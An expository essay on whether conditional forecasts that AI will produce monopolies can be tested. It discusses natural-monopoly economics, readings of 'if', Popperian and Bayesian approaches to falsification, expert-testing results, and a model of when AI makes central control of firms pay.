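# Can conditional forecasts of AI monopoly be tested?

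## The argument that AI leads to monopoly

A monopoly is a market in which one firm makes all or nearly all of the sales. Economists, lawyers and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether AI will create new monopolies. Few firms build the most capable AI models. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Some observers expect that number to fall. Others expect AI to leave fewer firms in industries that use AI rather than build it, such as retail or logistics, because one system could run operations that managers at many competing firms run now.

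Most of these predictions are conditional forecasts, which say how likely an outcome is if some condition holds. For example, if the central bank raises interest rates, house prices will probably fall. Such forecasts are common in economics but hard to check, because the condition may never occur and the word "probably" leaves room for exceptions. The forecast of AI monopoly is hard to check for both reasons.

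### The argument in full

Set out explicitly, the argument has two conditions, an outcome and a link between them.

Condition 1: AI becomes a central optimiser, making decisions that many managers or firms used to make separately.

Condition 2: Competition rewards consolidation, so that the largest firms tend to grow at the expense of the rest.

Outcome: One firm comes to dominate the market.

Link: If both conditions hold, the outcome probably follows.

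A central optimiser may be an AI system or a firm that uses one. A supermarket chain, for example, has a central optimiser if a single system at headquarters sets every price and places every order, but not if each store manager makes those decisions. Two old arguments explain why firms and whole economies have left so much to the people on the spot. Friedrich Hayek held that the relevant knowledge is scattered among those people, who cannot pass most of it on to a centre. Herbert Simon added that human minds have a limited capacity to process information, so a central planner could not use all of it anyway. AI directly addresses Simon's obstacle, but it addresses Hayek's only as far as sensors and records can capture what a local manager knows. Wide use of AI does not by itself create a central optimiser, because shops with separate AI assistants would still make their decisions separately.

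Consolidation is a fall in the number of independent firms in a market, or a rise in the share that the largest of them hold. Competition rewards it when size itself lets a firm undercut its rivals, earn more on each dollar it invests, or buy the others out. The extreme case is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Goldstein and Salib give the formal condition. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and two firms could divide a total output Q into Q1 and Q2, then in a natural monopoly

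C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

High fixed costs and low running costs are enough to produce a monopoly. Suppose that any firm in the market must spend F before it sells anything, and c for each unit afterwards. One firm can supply the whole market of Q units for F + cQ, while two firms would spend 2F + cQ to supply the same amount. A second firm also has little reason to enter, because if the two compete on price until it falls to c, neither recovers F.

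AI models seem to fit the pattern, since training one is very expensive and using it to answer a question is cheap. Goldstein and Salib accept the resemblance but reject the conclusion that AI leads to monopoly. They argue that other developers match the leading model about six months later at a fraction of the cost, so the large initial investment buys only a short lead.

The argument needs both a reward for size, which makes competition push firms to grow, and central optimisers, which are supposed to remove a limit on that growth. Large firms have long had some advantages of scale, yet most markets contain several firms, partly because a company becomes harder to manage as it grows. Head office loses track of the branches, and good managers have too much to oversee. Proponents think AI would remove this limit because a firm can copy software into each new division but not its best manager.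 Without a reward for size, central optimisers could leave a market with dozens of centrally run firms, none of them dominant.

Even then, monopoly would not be certain. Competition authorities could block the decisive mergers, two giant firms could compete without either prevailing, or a government could support a second supplier for reasons of national security. The link is therefore probabilistic, and anyone defending the argument should give some idea of how high the probability is.

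### Where the pieces come from

The argument combines points from several texts, and no single author has put it in exactly these words. Some of the texts make weaker claims than the combined argument does.

In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) argues that advanced AI could concentrate power far more than anything has so far. Hadshar comes close to the central-optimiser condition in writing that, once the systems of a few leading projects operate across the economy, government and the military, their goals will become the main force shaping the future. The leader's advantage comes from a feedback loop in which the first company to automate AI research gets better AI, which does better research and widens the lead. This could give the company a monopoly on AI, though Hadshar adds that it may be temporary. The world spends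 roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of its output, and a company that alone could sell a substitute might earn trillions.

Hadshar then asks whether such a company or country could outgrow everyone else. In the simplest version, it keeps its monopoly and grows faster than the rest of the world until it has more than 99 per cent of all resources. According to the profile, the requirements are demanding, since the leader would have to start with over half of world output, give up gains from trade in the short run and stop its technology from leaking to others. The feedback loop might also die out, or cheaper methods might give many companies equally good AI.

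*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an Oxford discussion paper in economics, states the consolidation condition most plainly. Carvalho argues that extreme concentration depends on whether advanced AI continues to require large capital spending and proprietary knowledge. If it does, the leading developers have lasting protection against competitors. In Carvalho's possible scenario for their expansion, governments that fear losing to China and badly need economic growth exempt AI companies from ordinary regulation and help to finance them. This support lowers the companies' cost of capital, which helps them buy energy suppliers, chip makers and developers of business software.

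Another mechanism is what economists call hold-up. A customer that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its operations around AI cannot easily go back, so the supplier can raise its prices and take much of the customer's profit. Carvalho calls the end state an "AI black hole" that swallows a large part of the global economy.

Less dramatic forecasts also point towards monopoly. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the commercial AI industry as "poised to become less competitive over time". *Neural Network Effects*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, discusses research by Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, who find a real risk that the market for large general-purpose models will tip towards monopoly.

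Some writers on AI risk go much further and treat concentration as close to determined. They argue that it requires very few assumptions. AI makes those who control it more productive, markets compound the advantage, and political correction comes too late. In their view, this can happen even if the AI works as intended and everyone acts in good faith. Political correction is late because the public becomes alarmed only after jobs are lost, legislation takes longer still, and the enriched firms lobby to weaken any laws that pass. Workers whom AI has already replaced also cannot strike, as earlier generations could while they organised against the trusts.

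This is the most ambitious form of the argument and, to my knowledge of its logic, the most exposed.

Rivalry between the United States and China could sustain two blocs of firms indefinitely, and hostility to corporate lobbying can help a candidate win an election as well as lose one.

The texts also differ on how likely the outcome is. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very harmful possibility. Hadshar considers extreme concentration likely enough to be very concerning but "far from guaranteed". Neither gives a numerical probability that AI would lead to monopoly, and the claim that monopoly will probably follow is stronger than what either of them says.

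### Three outcomes under one name

Arguments about AI and concentration often conflate three outcomes: one firm supplies AI, one firm dominates an industry that uses AI, and one group holds political power. Each could happen without the others.

Goldstein and Salib confine their case about the supply of AI to the market for general-purpose models, leaving aside chips, cloud computing and electricity. Even if they are right that no single firm will control the models, one firm could still dominate an industry that uses them, such as insurance or freight. Carvalho suggests that if models become cheap and plentiful, the profits may move to the companies that build applications on top of them. He compares this to the internet boom of the late 1990s, when investors expected infrastructure suppliers such as Cisco to make the great fortunes, but platforms such as Google, Facebook and Amazon made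 them instead. An application company with a slight edge could expand very fast because it could use AI agents instead of hiring. Conversely, a sole supplier of AI could serve thousands of competing firms, much as one electricity company may serve every factory in a district.

*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (Barnett, 2024) separates concentration in the development of AI, in the provision of AI services and in control over what the systems do. A few companies may develop the models while millions of users direct them. In that case, someone who calls AI highly concentrated and someone who calls it widely dispersed can both be right.

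Political power differs from market share. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. For a case to count as extreme, AI must help a small group acquire power, the group must use it to disempower most people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest it. A firm could hold 95 per cent of a market without meeting the second or third requirement.

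Economic and political power reinforce each other, as when a business owner pays for a politician's campaign, but a person can also have one without the other. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, an essay by a member of the group EuroSafeAI, uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political sources and finds them "surprisingly independent" in practice. For example, a powerful FBI official may have no way to become rich or famous.

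Carvalho gives a stronger reason to treat political power separately. He argues that elites supported public education and democratic reform partly because they needed workers and feared revolt. If AI and robots replace the workers, that motive disappears, however many companies sell the AI. Counting firms would not reveal this change, and looking at formal institutions might not either. An 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar describes a country that still holds elections, with voters content because they are growing richer, while a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Detecting this would require evidence that sales figures don't provide, about who prevails in disputes, who controls armed force and whether opponents can still remove those in charge. From here on, "monopoly" therefore means that one firm supplies AI or that one firm dominates an industry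 that uses it.

### Probability with a condition attached

A commuter's train is cancelled on 10 mornings out of 100. On 9 of those 10 mornings the commuter arrives late for work. The conditional probability of arriving late, given a cancellation, is the share of cancellation mornings that end in lateness:

P(late | cancelled) = P(late and cancelled) / P(cancelled) = 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9.

The vertical bar means "given". A cancellation almost always makes this commuter late, but cancellations make the commuter late on only 9 mornings in 100. Oversleeping or traffic may make the commuter late on other mornings, but those mornings don't affect the figure of 0.9.

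The same arithmetic separates the conditional claim about monopoly from the flat claim that monopoly is coming. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the two conditions have a probability of 0.3 of both holding, and that the link has a probability of 0.8. This path then contributes

0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

to the chance of monopoly. Somebody who accepts the argument completely, link included, may still think that monopoly by this path is unlikely.

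Monopoly could also arise in other ways, such as through a patent or a government licence. If the probability of monopoly is 0.1 when the conditions fail, these other paths add 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, bringing the total to 0.31. Without an estimate for the other paths, the total could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.94, so the link alone is a weak guide to how worried to be.

The 0.3 also needs care, because the two conditions may not be independent. If central optimisers let firms grow without becoming unwieldy, they also make size more rewarding. The joint probability is the probability that AI becomes a central optimiser times the probability that competition rewards consolidation if it does. If these are 0.5 and 0.6, the joint probability is 0.3. A forecaster who used a lower probability of consolidation, estimated for a world without central optimisers, would understate the chance that both conditions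 hold.

In his paper, Carvalho revised only one of these numbers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that other developers could freely download. Its release suggested that advanced AI might need far less money than people had thought. Carvalho concluded that a world without a moat had become much more likely, which lowers the probability of his condition. He did not change his view of what would happen if the moat survived.

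Critics object that no evidence could refute an argument with this structure. If no monopoly appears, its defenders can reply that the conditions never held, or that they had said only that monopoly was probable.

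## What counts as refuting a probability that depends on a condition

How much a condition protects a forecast from refutation depends on what the forecaster means by "if". A claim that something will "probably" happen cannot be strictly refuted, but evidence can still count heavily against a forecaster who has given a numerical probability.

### Three readings of "if"

Let A be the two conditions together and B be monopoly. "If A, then probably B" can mean at least three things, and different observations are relevant to each.

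The weakest reading is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is false only when A is true and B is false. Whenever A is false, the conditional is automatically true. "If Paris is in Spain, one firm will control AI" is a true material conditional, whatever becomes of AI. A forecaster who means "if" in this way claims only that A without B is improbable:

P(not A, or B) = 1 − P(A and not B).

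Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the conditions have a probability of 0.3 and that the probability of monopoly given those conditions is 0.8. The material conditional then has a probability of 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94. If the probability of monopoly given the conditions were only 0.2, the material conditional would still have a probability of 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76. Someone who thought monopoly unlikely even under the conditions could therefore truthfully say that the conditional is probably true. The material conditional also becomes more probable as the conditions become less likely, so critics are right to dismiss a forecast that asserts nothing more.

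If the forecast is read as a conditional probability, it concerns only the cases in which A holds. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti compared such a probability to a bet that is called off, with the stakes returned, if the condition fails. Forecasting platforms similarly annul a conditional question when its condition isn't met. If AI never becomes a central optimiser, that outcome counts neither for nor against a forecaster who gave a conditional probability of 0.8.

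A high conditional probability does not establish a causal claim, which means that A would bring about B and that preventing A would make B less likely. Suppose the conditions held in 20 industries and 16 of them became monopolies, giving a conditional probability of 0.8. In 15 of the 20, the government had licensed a single supplier and paid for its central AI system. All 15 became monopolies, but only 1 of the other 5 did. The licences explain nearly all the monopolies, and a ban on central AI systems would have prevented very few.

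| Reading | The conditions fail | The conditions hold and monopoly follows | The conditions hold and no monopoly follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | True automatically | True | False |
| Conditional probability | No result | Evidence for a high link | Evidence against a high link |
| Causal claim | Useful as a comparison case | Evidence for it, if other causes were absent | Evidence against it, unless something blocked the effect |

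Forecasts of AI monopoly usually combine the conditional probability with the causal claim, because forecasters also describe a mechanism. Testing the probability means waiting for the conditions to hold and seeing what happens, while testing the causal claim requires comparisons. These could be between similar industries where only some have put AI in charge of central decisions, or between regions of a chain that moves pricing to headquarters in half of them first. Such comparisons can begin long before central optimisers run a whole economy, and they matter most to people who want to prevent a monopoly.

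### Why one outcome cannot contradict 0.8

An observation contradicts a claim only if the claim excludes it. A link of 1 excludes the case in which the conditions hold and no monopoly follows, but a link of 0.8 gives that case a probability of 0.2, so observing it would not contradict the claim. No link strictly between 0 and 1 can be contradicted this way, even by repeated failures. If the link is 0.8, a run of n independent failures has a probability of 0.2ⁿ, which shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

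People who claim certainty are easier to refute, but that is a poor reason to prefer them. In the dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated promises investors that they will have their money back, and more, in two years. A sceptic expects the company to collapse but admits that it might survive another two years if enough new investors join. The spokesperson then calls the sceptic's theory unfalsifiable. By the strict standard, the spokesperson's claim is the more refutable of the two, yet a sensible investor would disbelieve it.

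Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of an empirical theory, conceded in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, English edition 1959) that a probability statement excludes no observation. A fair coin, for example, can land heads a thousand times in a row. Yet physicists do reject statistical hypotheses, and Popper justified this as a decision about method. Scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis had prohibited them, and they refuse to explain a reproducible regularity as a long series of accidents. This decision is not logically required, but without it they could never reject a statistical hypothesis.

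Applying Popper's decision takes some care, because improbable things happen constantly. If someone tosses a fair coin 900 times, even the most probable result, exactly 450 heads, has a probability of less than 3 per cent. A scientist who rejected a hypothesis whenever an improbable result turned up would reject the fairness of every coin. Donald Gillies addressed this problem in *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements* (1971). Under his rule, the investigator marks off a set of possible results whose combined probability is small, commonly no more than 5 per cent, if the hypothesis is true. Each result in the set must also be much less probable than the most probable result. If the observed result falls in the set, the investigator treats the hypothesis as falsified. For the fair coin, the set can include 300 heads but not 450, because 450 is the most probable result.

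By this standard, a single failure does not refute a link of 0.8, because failure had a probability of 0.2. At a threshold of 5 per cent, one failure could refute only a link above 0.95. Two independent failures would refute a link of 0.8 at that threshold, since their joint probability is 0.04, and three would refute it even at 1 per cent, since theirs is 0.008. Refuting a link of 0.6 at the 1 per cent threshold would take six failures in a row, because five still have a probability of just over 0.01.

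Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose the conditions held in ten independent industries and five became monopolies. If the probability of monopoly under those conditions were 0.8, the chance of seeing five or fewer monopolies would be about 3 per cent, so an investigator using the 5 per cent threshold would reject 0.8. The same test would not reject a probability of 0.6 even if only three of the ten industries became monopolies.

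### How far one failure moves the odds

Gillies's rule ends in a verdict on one hypothesis, and often there is too little evidence for a verdict. A comparison of two hypotheses can make use of even a single case. Suppose that a claimant puts the link at 0.8 and a rival puts it at 0.2. The conditions hold, and no monopoly comes. The claimant gave this result a probability of 0.2, and the rival gave it 0.8. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, is therefore 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Bayes's rule multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio:

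odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

An observer who began with even odds between the two now has odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance that the claimant is right. Someone who began at 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, ends at 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent. Both observers have good reason to be less confident in the claimant's number, though it has not been refuted.

More cautious numbers produce a weaker test. If the claimant had put the link at 0.6 and the rival at 0.4, the same failure would have had a likelihood ratio of 2 to 3, and even odds would have fallen only to a 40 per cent chance that the claimant was right. The difference grows as independent failures accumulate:

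| Independent failures in a row | Probability if the link is 0.8 | Chance that 0.8 is right, against 0.2 | Probability if the link is 0.6 | Chance that 0.6 is right, against 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.4 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 6% | 0.16 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 1.5% | 0.064 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.00006 | 0.02% | 0.004 | 8% |

The percentages assume even odds at the start and that one of the two numbers is correct.

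A forecaster who says only "probably" can mean 0.8 while trying to persuade people and 0.6 after the forecast fails, which halves the penalty. Writing down a number beforehand prevents this. The rival has to write one down too, because the calculation needs a second probability and "I don't think so" is as vague as "probably".

Doubt about whether the conditions held also weakens the test. Suppose that observers, before they learn the outcome, are only 70 per cent sure that the conditions hold, and that both forecasters give a 0.9 probability of no monopoly if they do not. The claimant's overall probability of seeing no monopoly is

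0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41,

and the rival's is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83.

The likelihood ratio is now about 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 4, so a probability of 50 per cent falls to about 33 per cent. The familiar defence that the conditions never really held therefore works only to the extent that nobody can tell whether they did, and a claimant who had agreed in advance how to recognise the conditions could not use it.

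Forecasters who claim that the evidence already supports them can also be checked for consistency. Before seeing a piece of evidence, a consistent person's confidence must equal the average of the levels it might move to, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose somebody is 50 per cent confident in the forecaster's view and thinks there is a 0.8 probability that one of the leading AI developers will drop out of the market this year. If a dropout would raise the person's confidence to 55 per cent, the absence of one must lower it to 30 per cent, because 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 50. Anyone who treats each dropout as confirmation, but would not lose confidence after a year without one, is reasoning inconsistently. Carvalho's response to DeepSeek passes this check, since cheaper models made him less confident that the leaders' advantage would last.

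### One world economy

Three failures in a row would do much to settle the matter, but there is only one world economy, and advanced AI will arrive in it only once. Popper thought that a few stray observations should not overthrow a theory. He asked for a reproducible effect, but nobody can rerun the 2030s. Richard von Mises defined probability as the long-run frequency of a result in a repeatable series and concluded that a single event has no probability at all, so he would have considered a link of 0.8 for the whole economy meaningless.

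People who treat probability as a degree of belief can avoid that conclusion. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute's blog gives the example of a symmetric die with 1,500 sides. Someone who has never seen such a die land can still give each side a probability of 1 in 1,500, so a probability doesn't have to be based on repetition. But the example doesn't help much with monopoly, because the die's shape justifies the number and markets have no comparable symmetry. A forecaster has to get the 0.8 from economic theory and similar cases, and the dispute is largely about which cases are similar.

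Comparing industries is the most natural substitute for observing repeated worlds. Insurers, hauliers and supermarkets may hand decisions to central systems at different times, and each industry that does so provides a case if competition there also rewards consolidation. National markets can provide more cases where foreign firms do not already dominate them. These cases are evidence only about the forecast that one firm will dominate an industry that uses AI. The supply of general-purpose models is close to a single world market, so testing the forecast that one firm will supply AI requires looser comparisons, such as with earlier technologies that had high fixed costs.

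Even where industries do provide cases, they are not independent. They buy models from the same few developers and face the same interest rates and competition authorities. If a single court ruling blocks mergers in three industries, the three failures amount to something closer to one. Against a link of 0.8 they would then have a probability nearer to 0.2 than to 0.008. Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If every pair of n cases has a correlation of r, the average of the cases carries about as much information as

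n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten industries with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent industries, and with a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about five. An investigator would therefore learn more from a few industries in different countries, under different regulators and with different suppliers, than from a long list of American ones.

Another substitute is the forecaster's record. If someone has given a probability of 0.8 to 50 unrelated events and about 40 happened, their next 0.8 deserves some trust, even for a unique event. But this is evidence about the forecaster, whose skill at predicting elections or product launches may not carry over to a transformation without close precedent.

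Researchers can also test each step of the mechanism separately. For example, if AI removes the managerial limit on a firm's size, costs should stop rising as firms that adopt central systems add branches. Thousands of firms could supply data on this. If their costs kept rising with size, that would cast serious doubt on the causal claim before anyone knew whether a monopoly would form. Finding that costs stopped rising would be less decisive, because a competition authority could still block the last step.

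### Whether the charge applies to both sides

Critics of AI forecasts often call one side's view unfalsifiable. The best-developed argument about this accusation concerns human extinction, but the same logic applies to monopoly. The post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggested that an AI company could make public, testable claims about its ability to control its systems, so that a failure would be impossible to deny. A commenter, 1a3orn, replied that people who fear AI did not need a company's help. They could make surprising predictions of their own about matters short of extinction, and everyone would see whether their theories had any predictive value.

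The critics mainly targeted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the major powers to halt frontier AI development worldwide (Duleba, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, 2024). They argued that if an understanding of intelligence justifies near-certainty about the end, it should also justify some distinctive predictions about the years before it. An astronomer who warns of an asteroid can usually tell people where to look for it in the sky. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) repeated the charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and argued that the book lacks the evidence its title would lead a reader to expect. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the paper objected to the assumption that only empirical evidence should count.

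In the LessWrong thread, another commenter replied to 1a3orn that falsifiability is relative and symmetric. The commenter's example is a warning that a fire in a room will grow and kill the dog inside. This warning is easy to test against the view that the fire will go out, but it can't yet be tested against the view that the fire will grow and the dog will survive, because both predict that the fire will grow. When two people expect the same observations, neither can call the other's view unfalsifiable without accepting the same criticism.

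Opponents of this view point out that the ordinary definition involves only one theory. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, so a claim can be falsifiable when its denial isn't. Popper's example, reproduced on the forum page *Karl Popper summoning demons*, is the claim that there is a sequence of Latin verses which makes the Devil appear if someone recites it in the right way at the right time and place. One successful recitation would verify the claim, but no number of failures could refute it, since there would always be other verses to try. A single success would refute the denial, but nothing could ever prove it. "One day a single firm will control AI" resembles the claim about the verses, because even a century without a monopoly wouldn't contradict it.

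Defenders of symmetry can reply that anyone who expects an event must give some probability to its happening in any particular period, so each period that passes without it is evidence against their claim, even if nothing dramatically refutes it. Suppose a claimant is sure that a monopoly will come within ten years of the conditions being met, and thinks each year equally likely, while a rival is sure that none will come. An observer who starts with even odds should give the claimant a 33 per cent chance of being right after five years without a monopoly, and 9 per cent after nine.

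But the calculation depends on the ten-year limit. If a claimant spreads the same expectation over a thousand years, ten years without the predicted outcome are almost no evidence against the claim. An observer can't do the calculation at all if the claimant gives no dates.

Most of the disagreement comes from the two definitions. The relative one is more useful for testing forecasts, because a likelihood ratio always compares two views. A count of AI developers next year therefore cannot settle a dispute between a claimant who expects monopoly in 2040 and a rival who expects none, if both expect several developers next year. The rival gains nothing by pointing out that the claimant's view has survived no test, because the same is true of the rival's view. The critics are still right that some claims are harder to test than their denials, and a forecaster can make a claim even harder to test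 by leaving out the date.

### Untestable in principle and untestable so far

Many claims that were untestable when first made became testable later. According to *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, atomic theories were plausible speculation without significant evidence until chemists and physicists found support for them in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Someone who dismissed atoms as unscientific in 1750 would have been right that the evidence was lacking, but atoms turned out to exist. The paper also argues that proposals move along a scale as evidence comes in, and that no simple test can fix their place on it.

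A claim can be true even if no one can test it. Cosmologists expect that the expansion of space will carry distant galaxies out of sight in about 100 billion years. Astronomers living then could not test the claim that billions of other galaxies exist, and their observations would suggest that all matter lies in a single clump.

Some versions of the monopoly forecast are untestable in principle. For example, "AI will lead to monopoly unless something prevents it" is untestable if the speaker accepts any explanation at all as the thing that prevented it, because no result could ever count against the claim. A forecast with dates, a stated link and recognisable conditions may also be untested today, but only because central optimisers do not yet run whole industries. If the conditions never hold, the conditional probability will never be tested, even though the forecast had a clear meaning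 and somebody could have lost money betting on it.

An endpoint is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it, as forecasters in this position sometimes argue. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can tell in which minute it will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour. Physicists can be confident about this because they have measured the half-life on huge numbers of other atoms. Climate scientists who project temperatures for 2100 also project them for 2040 and 2070, and they would lose credibility if the earlier figures were badly wrong. A forecaster who is confident about monopoly in 2040 but expects nothing unusual before then has neither repeated measurements nor intermediate results to support that confidence, and so should explain where it comes from.

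### Passing a test without knowledge

Even a refutable prediction may come from somebody who knows nothing about the subject. Suppose a forecaster with no knowledge of AI secretly draws a whole number from 1 to 100 at random and gets 37. The forecaster then predicts that the largest AI developer's market share in 2035, rounded up to a whole percentage, will not be 37. The prediction is precise and dated, and sales figures could refute it. Yet whatever the share turns out to be, the random draw gave the forecaster a 99% chance of being right.

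In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) prove a much more general version of this result. In their model, a tester hires someone who may or may not be an expert to supply a theory of a process that produces data period after period. The theory must give a probability for what comes next after every possible history. The tester insists on a falsifiable theory, and the supposed expert incurs a penalty if the data later contradict it, meaning that something happens to which the theory gave a very low probability. Olszewski and Sandroni show that these terms don't screen out an ignorant but strategic person, who can choose among falsifiable theories at random in a way that keeps the chance of a penalty small whatever data appear.

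The proof treats the situation as a game between the supposed expert and nature. If the expert knew how nature would choose the process, even if nature chose by lottery, the expert could offer a theory that was very likely to pass, because a fair test must rarely reject the truth. By the minimax theorem of game theory, if there is a good reply to every lottery nature might use, there is also a single lottery over theories that does well against everything nature might do. Someone who knows nothing about the process can therefore be very likely to pass by picking a theory with that lottery.

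The result depends on several assumptions. The tester has no prior knowledge that would exclude any possible process, so every kind of theory is admissible. The supposed expert can randomise, and the tester judges the theory on its own against the data. Changing these assumptions can make effective tests possible again. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2010) limit the admissible theories to those whose unknown features an observer could learn from data and then use for prediction. They ask the expert to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp forecast of future frequencies. An expert who knows the process passes their test, and an ignorant one cannot reliably pass it.

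A forecast of AI monopoly provides far less evidence for a test than a long stream of data, but it makes a forecaster's ignorance harder to hide if a rival has to answer the same question. The prediction about 37 per cent would earn its author almost no credit in that comparison, because a rival who knew nothing about AI would also have given it a probability of about 99 per cent. But when one forecaster gives monopoly a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, one of them will do worse in the comparison if the conditions hold.

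## Measuring whether AI has become a central decision-maker

The first condition of the monopoly forecast is that AI becomes a central optimiser. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in detail that this will happen. They model when a company does better by moving control from local managers to headquarters, and derive predictions that researchers can compare with data on firms.

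### Hayek's argument as a model

Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" was a reply to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy efficiently. Hayek argued that no board could collect the practical knowledge that different people hold, such as which lorries are travelling half empty or which surplus stock could cover a shortage. Such facts change quickly, and people often cannot put what they know into words.

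Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this with a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two cafés. Either the managers or headquarters can own the cafés. Everyone chooses how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and then they share the proceeds. Each person's share depends partly on what they could have earned with fewer partners, so a manager who owns her café can bargain for more and has a stronger reason to invest in it.

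The sharing rule is the Shapley value, which averages what a person adds to the group over every order in which the members could join. The two managers cannot form a partnership without headquarters, so a manager who joins before headquarters adds only what she could produce alone. This happens in half of the orders. In a sixth of them she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining third she joins last. These fractions become the weights on her incentives.

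Two quantities determine who should own the cafés:

- The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. If coordination adds nothing, λ is 1.
- Local autonomy, α, is the share of the return on her extra effort that a manager could still obtain without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose for the moment that headquarters can learn everything the managers know. Central ownership multiplies the value of a manager's partnership with headquarters by λ, while local ownership gives her something to fall back on if the partnership fails. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if

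λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total if the inequality holds. With α at 0.2, coordination would have to make effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

Hayek's objection changes the result. If a manager cannot pass on her knowledge, her café is worthless to headquarters without her. Headquarters and the other manager then gain nothing from controlling both cafés when she is absent, so λ drops out of the comparison. Central ownership takes away the managers' fallback and gives headquarters no new reason to invest, so in this version local ownership is better however large the gain from coordination would have been.

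### Two ways AI could change the result

AI can turn local knowledge into something a company can copy. Software can read old paper records, and a system trained on transcripts or sensor data can learn skills that workers have but can't explain. It can also find patterns that nobody there had noticed, as fraud detection systems do. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now learn this from till data. Once headquarters can obtain the knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

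AI can also increase how much information headquarters can process, which was Simon's concern. Suppose a chain has N branches and headquarters can process information from only K of them in time to coordinate them. If the managers are alike, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In a chain with 10 branches and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.49 if headquarters can process 5 branches. If AI lets headquarters process all 10, λ need only exceed 1.24. A chain with a coordination gain (λ) of 1.5 would meet the condition only after the improvement.

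The ratio of branches to capacity matters more than capacity alone. A chain with 20 branches and room for 10 needs a λ above 2.44, almost as high as the smaller chain needed before its system improved. A firm that expands as fast as its AI improves may therefore get no closer to the threshold, which is a problem for a forecast in which central control and growth reinforce each other.

The model also overstates how much extra capacity helps, because it gives no partnership benefit to a branch that headquarters owns but cannot process. A real chain could send that branch a standard menu and a price list. If the branch did as well as in an uncoordinated partnership, the same calculation would put the threshold for a capacity of 5 at about 1.49 instead of 2.49. Raising capacity from 5 branches to 10 would still favour central ownership, but much less strongly.

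### What the model allows a test to show

Both inequalities are sufficient but not necessary conditions for central ownership. Suppose researchers measured a pair of cafés and found an α of 0.2 and a λ of 1.4, below the threshold of 1.6. This would not refute the theory, because central ownership could still be better if headquarters' own investments, such as a good ordering system, were worth far more than the managers' efforts. λ and α would also be very difficult to measure, since they describe the return on effort that contracts cannot specify and company accounts do not record.

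The direction in which firms shift control is easier to test. In the model, greater capacity strengthens incentives under central ownership but leaves them unchanged under local ownership. Other things equal, firms whose systems improve most should therefore shift control towards headquarters. If they instead kept giving local managers more discretion, that would be evidence against the proposed mechanism.

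Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow exceptions. They say centralisation need not rise steadily during the transition, because local managers can react faster in turbulent periods. Laws may require a human decision, and machines may still handle rare cases badly. These qualifications are reasonable if anyone defending the forecast names the turbulent industries in advance and says how long the exception may last.

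A test must also separate ownership from decisions, because the model is about who owns the cafés and the monopoly forecast is about who makes the choices. A ride-hailing company can set every fare centrally even though the drivers own their cars. Someone who looked only at the company's assets would miss a central optimiser that directs thousands of people.

The chapter makes three predictions that do not require measuring λ: firms will grow larger on average, industries will become more concentrated, and local managers will lose autonomy. Researchers have data on the first two. The chapter relies mainly on examples from retailing for the third.

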